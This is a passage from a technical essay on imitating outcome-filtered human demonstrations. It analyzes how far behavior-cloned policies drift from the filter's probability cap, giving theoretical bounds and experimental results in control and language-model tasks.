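| Clone that sees the step and running count | 8.21 | 100% | 1.8% | 18.3 | 2.91 |

The memoryless clone can't adjust to how its run is going, so its scores spread in both directions. About a quarter of its runs score below 8, although no run in its training data did, and it produces the flawless run far too often.

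An engineer who monitored only KL divergence would miss this and conclude that cloning had made the policy safer, because the memoryless clone is closer to human behavior than the filter is, at 2.24 nats instead of 2.91. The 0.67-nat difference measures how much the choices within a kept run depend on each other, and the clone has lost that dependence.

Filtering the clone's own runs doesn't fix the problem. Of the runs in which it scores 8 or more, 19% are flawless, which is 193 times the human rate. Letting the clone remember one previous choice barely helps, because the filter depends on the total score.

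The problem persists in long tasks. Suppose people make thousands of 50/50 choices and the filter keeps the top 10% of runs by score. About one human run in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above average. Filtering raises that to about one kept run in 74, the tenfold increase that the cap allows. A memoryless clone scores that high in about one run in nine, or 79 times as often as people do. About 68% of the clone's runs would pass the filter.

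Filtering may make some information about the past unnecessary. If one demonstrator in ten is an expert and the filter keeps only the experts' runs, the clone doesn't need to work out whom it is imitating, unlike a model trained on everyone's runs. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tested the latter kind of model on Atari games, using recordings of a program at many stages of its training. Limiting the model to the latest moment of play cut its score on Pong from 106 to 2.5 and on Breakout from 268 to 74, where 100 is a professional player's score. The paper suggests that the history lets the model identify which policy produced the actions. The test used return-conditioned policies, so it doesn't show how much memory matters after filtering.

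### Fitting error over a whole run

Real clones also make errors because they learn from a limited number of runs. In Ross and Bagnell's analysis, the resulting loss of score can grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth isn't inevitable. They analyzed clones trained with the *log loss*, which penalizes a policy by ln(1/probability) for each action in the data, and measured the error on whole runs instead of single steps. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

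d² = Σ ( √S(τ) − √C(τ) )²,

where S(τ) is the probability of a run under the policy being imitated and C(τ) its probability under the clone. The distance d² is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. If training chooses among M candidate policies using n runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

d² ≤ 2 · ln(M/δ)/n.

The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. The result requires that one of the candidates be exactly the policy to imitate. It also helps to use the same parameters at every step, because if each step has its own, ln M and therefore the bound grow in proportion to the length.

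For a filter, n is the number of kept runs. If the filter keeps only successes, the clone's failure rate is at most d², because sorting runs into successes and failures can't increase d². With 1,100 candidates and 95% confidence, ln(M/δ) is 10, so 10,000 kept runs guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.2%, however many steps the task has.

The same argument protects much less well against rare harm. For any event E,

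C(E) ≤ ( √S(E) + d )².

If people cause a disaster once in a million runs, a filter with a cap of 18.3 allows it in up to 0.0018% of kept runs. A clone trained on 10,000 kept runs could cause it in 0.24% of its runs, about 130 times as often. To guarantee at most double the filter's rate, we would need about 6.4 million kept runs, which at p = 5.5% means 116 million demonstrations. A real clone may do much better than this worst case, but we can't tell from its training loss, because the disaster is too rare to affect the loss.

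Foster and colleagues also trained clones of expert programs on a simulated walker and an Atari game, at several task lengths. With total reward scaled to the same range at each length, the clones fell no further short of the experts on longer tasks. Results for generated text were similar but less clear.

Return-conditioned policies have a weaker guarantee. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the score these policies lose through imperfect fitting by a quantity that grows with the square of the task's length, and they report essentially the same result for cloning the top fraction p of runs. Performing nearly as well as the best possible policy may also require p to shrink exponentially as the task gets longer, which leaves almost no runs to train on.

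### How removed behavior comes back

The log loss heavily penalizes a clone for giving a low probability to something in the data. It penalizes the opposite mistake, giving some probability to things that never happen in the data, only slightly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* analyzes a clone for small tasks that makes this mistake on purpose. In each state and step, the clone adds one to the count of every available action:

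probability of action a = (times a occurs + 1) / (times the state occurs + number of actions).

Adding one to each action count keeps the clone's KL divergence from its demonstrator finite, but it also restores actions that the filter removed. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 runs of the ten-choice task and keeps the 55 or so that score at least 8. About 35 of these reach the last choice with two worse choices already made, and all of them then choose the better option. The clone makes a third worse choice there with probability 1/37, or 2.7%. Only about one kept run starts with two worse choices, so after that start the clone makes a third with probability 1/3. After three worse choices, the clone has no data and picks at random.

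If people never take some action because it is dangerous, adding one to every action's count makes the clone take it sometimes. The ratio of the clone's probability of that action to the human's then has no finite cap, even with perfect data about everything else.

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues also fails if no candidate can represent the filtered policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues studied this problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). One of their examples is a memoryless policy that imitates someone who uses the whole history. If the best candidate's squared distance from the demonstrator is ε², log-loss training can choose one whose squared distance is on the order of ε² times the length of the task, capped at a constant.

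Cloning can fail in an even simpler way. One candidate policy might match the kept runs almost perfectly but give probability zero to a harmless action found in one run out of 1,000. Once that run appears in the data, the candidate's loss is infinite, and training selects a much worse candidate that gives no action probability zero.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that sums per-step penalties can produce error that grows in proportion to the run's length. A method that compares whole runs avoids this, but it requires an optimization that is impractical for large models. In the ten-choice task, a better objective would help little. Among memoryless policies that treat every step alike, the closest to the kept runs takes the better option about 85% of the time, and its squared distance from those runs is only 3% smaller than the clone's. The problem is the missing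 count, which a memoryless policy cannot keep however it is fitted.

### Noisy demonstrators

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, considered demonstrators who sometimes slip. At each step, the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and does something else with probability η. The goal is to match the good policy, not the demonstrator. If the learner has only recordings, the number of runs it needs can grow as

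(1/(1 − η))^H,

where H is the number of steps. This is a worst case, but it holds even when the learner knows how often the slips happen and what they look like. If η is much smaller than 1/H, the factor is close to one.

The theorem is about recordings without scores, so it doesn't apply directly to filtering by outcome. But the number of demonstrations a filter needs can also grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose people slip on 5% of steps in a 100-step task and any slip ruins the result. Only 0.6% of runs pass, so it takes 169 demonstrations on average to get one that the filter keeps. If the slips instead don't affect the score, the filter keeps them and the clone learns them.

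Sriraman and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by letting the student act and asking the noisy expert what to do in the states the student reaches. The number of queries then grows only polynomially with the length. If the expert's good policy always picks the same action in the same state, and the slips are not too frequent and not concentrated on one action, the number of queries doesn't depend on the length.

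This remedy is hard to combine with filtering. A hospital can ask a nurse what she would do in a new situation, but her answer comes from the human distribution, not the filtered one. Nobody can say what a nurse would do there in the best 5% of shifts, because that would require knowing the probability that the shift passes the filter after each possible action.

### Filtered clones in control tasks

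Pass-or-fail tasks provide a simple test of whether a cloned policy reproduces the filter, because every kept run succeeds and an exact clone would always succeed too. The table shows tests on simulated tasks and one on a real robot arm, with scores out of about 100.

| Task | Runs kept | Score of kept runs | Clone of kept runs | Clone of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 random runs | about 3% | 100 | 69.9 | 1.4 |
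| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random runs | about 3% | 100 | 95.1 | 1.6 |
| Lifting a cube | 16% | 100 | 94 | 46 |
| Moving a can to its container | 18% | 100 | 84 | 45 |
| Four-legged robot, average of six maze datasets | all successes | 100 | 41.4 | 16.7 |
| Real robot arm, pick and place | 50% | at least 93.5 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

The Key-to-Door task comes from *Decision Transformer*. An agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. The demonstrations are random movement, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. Imitating only the successful ones produces a policy that nearly always succeeds, so filtering can improve greatly on its demonstrators. The comparison between the two rows fits the theory for successful runs. Ten times as much data cut the failure rate from 30% to 5%, a factor of six. The factor would have been about three if the error shrank with the inverse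 square root of the amount of data, and ten if it shrank in inverse proportion to that amount.

*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) tests cloning on the cube and can tasks, using recordings of programs at various stages of training. It lists 244 of 1,500 runs for the cube and 716 of 3,900 for the can, which appear to be the successes. Filtering roughly doubled the success rate in both tasks. But the clones of all runs didn't reproduce their data either. The cube clone succeeded 46% of the time, whereas an exact clone would have succeeded only 16% of the time if 16% of the recorded runs did. Part of the difference may come from reporting the best result during training. The rest suggests that these clones smooth out some of the variation in the recordings. This smoothing raises scores, but the ratio cap no longer applies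 to a clone whose behavior differs from its training data.

The cube also starts each run in a random position, so easy positions are probably more common in the successful demonstrations than in the runs a clone will face.

In the maze experiments in *RvS*, filtering raised the average from 16.7 to 41.4. More than half of the clones' attempts still failed, although their training data contained no failures. The program that produced the recordings used its history, so a clone that sees only the current position can't fully imitate it. Limited data and different starting positions may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

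The success rate gives a lower limit on how far a clone is from the kept runs. If the clone passes the filter in a fraction r of its runs, then

KL(kept runs‖clone) ≥ ln(1/r).

That is at least 0.88 nats in the mazes and 0.06 for the cube. The memoryless clone in the ten-choice task passes 74% of the time, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.30 nats. The true figure is 0.67.

Filtering can also lower scores. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) trained clones on the best recordings from a real robot arm. In a pick-and-place task, the best half of the recordings was 304 runs, all scoring at least 0.935 out of 1. A clone of those runs averaged 0.723, while a clone of all the runs averaged 0.818. Clones of the best 70% and the best 90% both averaged 0.789. In three easier tasks, keeping the best 90% also lowered the average slightly. The scores varied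 a lot, so some of these differences may be noise, but none of the six filtered clones did better than the clone of all the data for the same task.

*RvS* includes the most relevant recordings, which are of people controlling a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. Keeping the top 10% of runs had very different effects on three datasets:

| Kitchen recordings | Clone of all runs | Clone of the top 10% |
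|---|---|---|
| Every run completes all the subtasks | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Some runs complete them in sequence | 38.0 | 66.0 |
| No run completes them in sequence | 51.5 | 40.0 |

Filtering helped when the recordings mixed complete and incomplete runs. When every run was already good, it removed nine tenths of a small dataset and left no better behavior to imitate. When no run did everything in order, filtering had no good whole run to select. Carey's Hopper and pinball results fit the same pattern. Filtering worked there only when it could select better runs and leave the clone enough of them to learn from.

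In *Decision Transformer*, cloning the best 10% of the data instead of all of it raised the average score on eight robot datasets from 39.5 to 56.7. On Atari games, it lowered the score from 85 to 2.5 on Pong and from 139 to 28.5 on Breakout. The amount of data left after filtering may explain the difference, because the Atari recordings were already only 1% of a larger collection. Omori and colleagues also found that cloning the best 10% raised the score across nine robot datasets, from 38.7 to 78.2, though not every dataset improved.

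An engineer can't easily tell from the training data whether a clone will do well. In the kitchen tasks, *RvS* found that clones' errors on held-out recordings were related to their scores when they acted, but too loosely to be a reliable guide. The shape of the clone's predictions can also matter. In a separate set of tasks, policies that could give several distinct actions a high probability did at least as well as those that predicted a single bell curve. When the recorded actions are split between two opposites, a bell curve gives the highest probability to actions in the middle, as Carey's Hopper clone did.

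A high score isn't evidence that the cap holds, either. If the memoryless clone in the ten-choice task always took its most likely action, it would pick the better option every time, so it would pass the filter in every run but produce the flawless run 1,024 times as often as people do. Testing the cap requires measuring how often the clone and the human demonstrators do particular things, including things the score ignores, and none of these experiments measured that.

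### Language models

A language model can normally see everything it has written, so memory is less of a problem than for a robot. Fitting the filtered rule exactly is a much bigger problem. To follow that rule on a new mathematics problem, the model would have to know how each possible next token changes the chance of a correct answer. A model that followed it exactly would solve every problem it had any chance of solving. A model cloned from correct answers that still makes mistakes on such problems has therefore not reproduced the filter.

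Sriraman and colleagues trained a small student model, Gemma3-270M, to imitate a larger teacher, Gemma3-1B, on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher solved 60% of the test problems under normal sampling and none under very random sampling. A student trained by ordinary cloning on the very random answers also solved none, while one version of their method, which queries the teacher on the student's own text, made some progress. When the teacher sampled normally, that method and related ones also did substantially better than cloning. The student probably couldn't represent the teacher exactly, so this result is consistent with the theory of Rohatgi and colleagues.

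Their setup shows when filtering answers by outcome could help, although they did not do this themselves. A filter for correct answers would keep roughly 60% of the normal teacher's answers and none of the random teacher's.

Their second task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. A noisy teacher made a random error with 20% probability at each token, and every token after the first error was random too. Ordinary cloning learned nothing from this teacher, even after more than a million examples. Keeping only the chains with the right final digit might not have helped. Suppose a chain has 31 steps, each with a 20% chance of starting the errors, and the last digit is random after an error. Only one chain in 1,000 is then free of errors, but one in seven of the others ends on the right digit by luck. More than 99% of the kept chains would therefore contain errors,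 and a perfect clone would reproduce those errors.

Language models also get a different problem each time, so they don't meet the condition that every run starts in the same state. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 99% of human answers correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. A filter that keeps all the correct answers has p = 50% and a cap of 2, and almost all the answers it keeps are to easy problems. A perfect clone still gets hard problems half the time, and on those it produces each correct answer 100 times as often as people do, along with any hidden harm in it.

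An engineer can restore the cap by ranking the answers to each problem separately and keeping the same top fraction for every problem. Every problem then has the same pass probability, p, and an exact clone makes no answer more than 1/p times as likely as it was before filtering. But on a hard problem, most of the best 10% of answers will be wrong.
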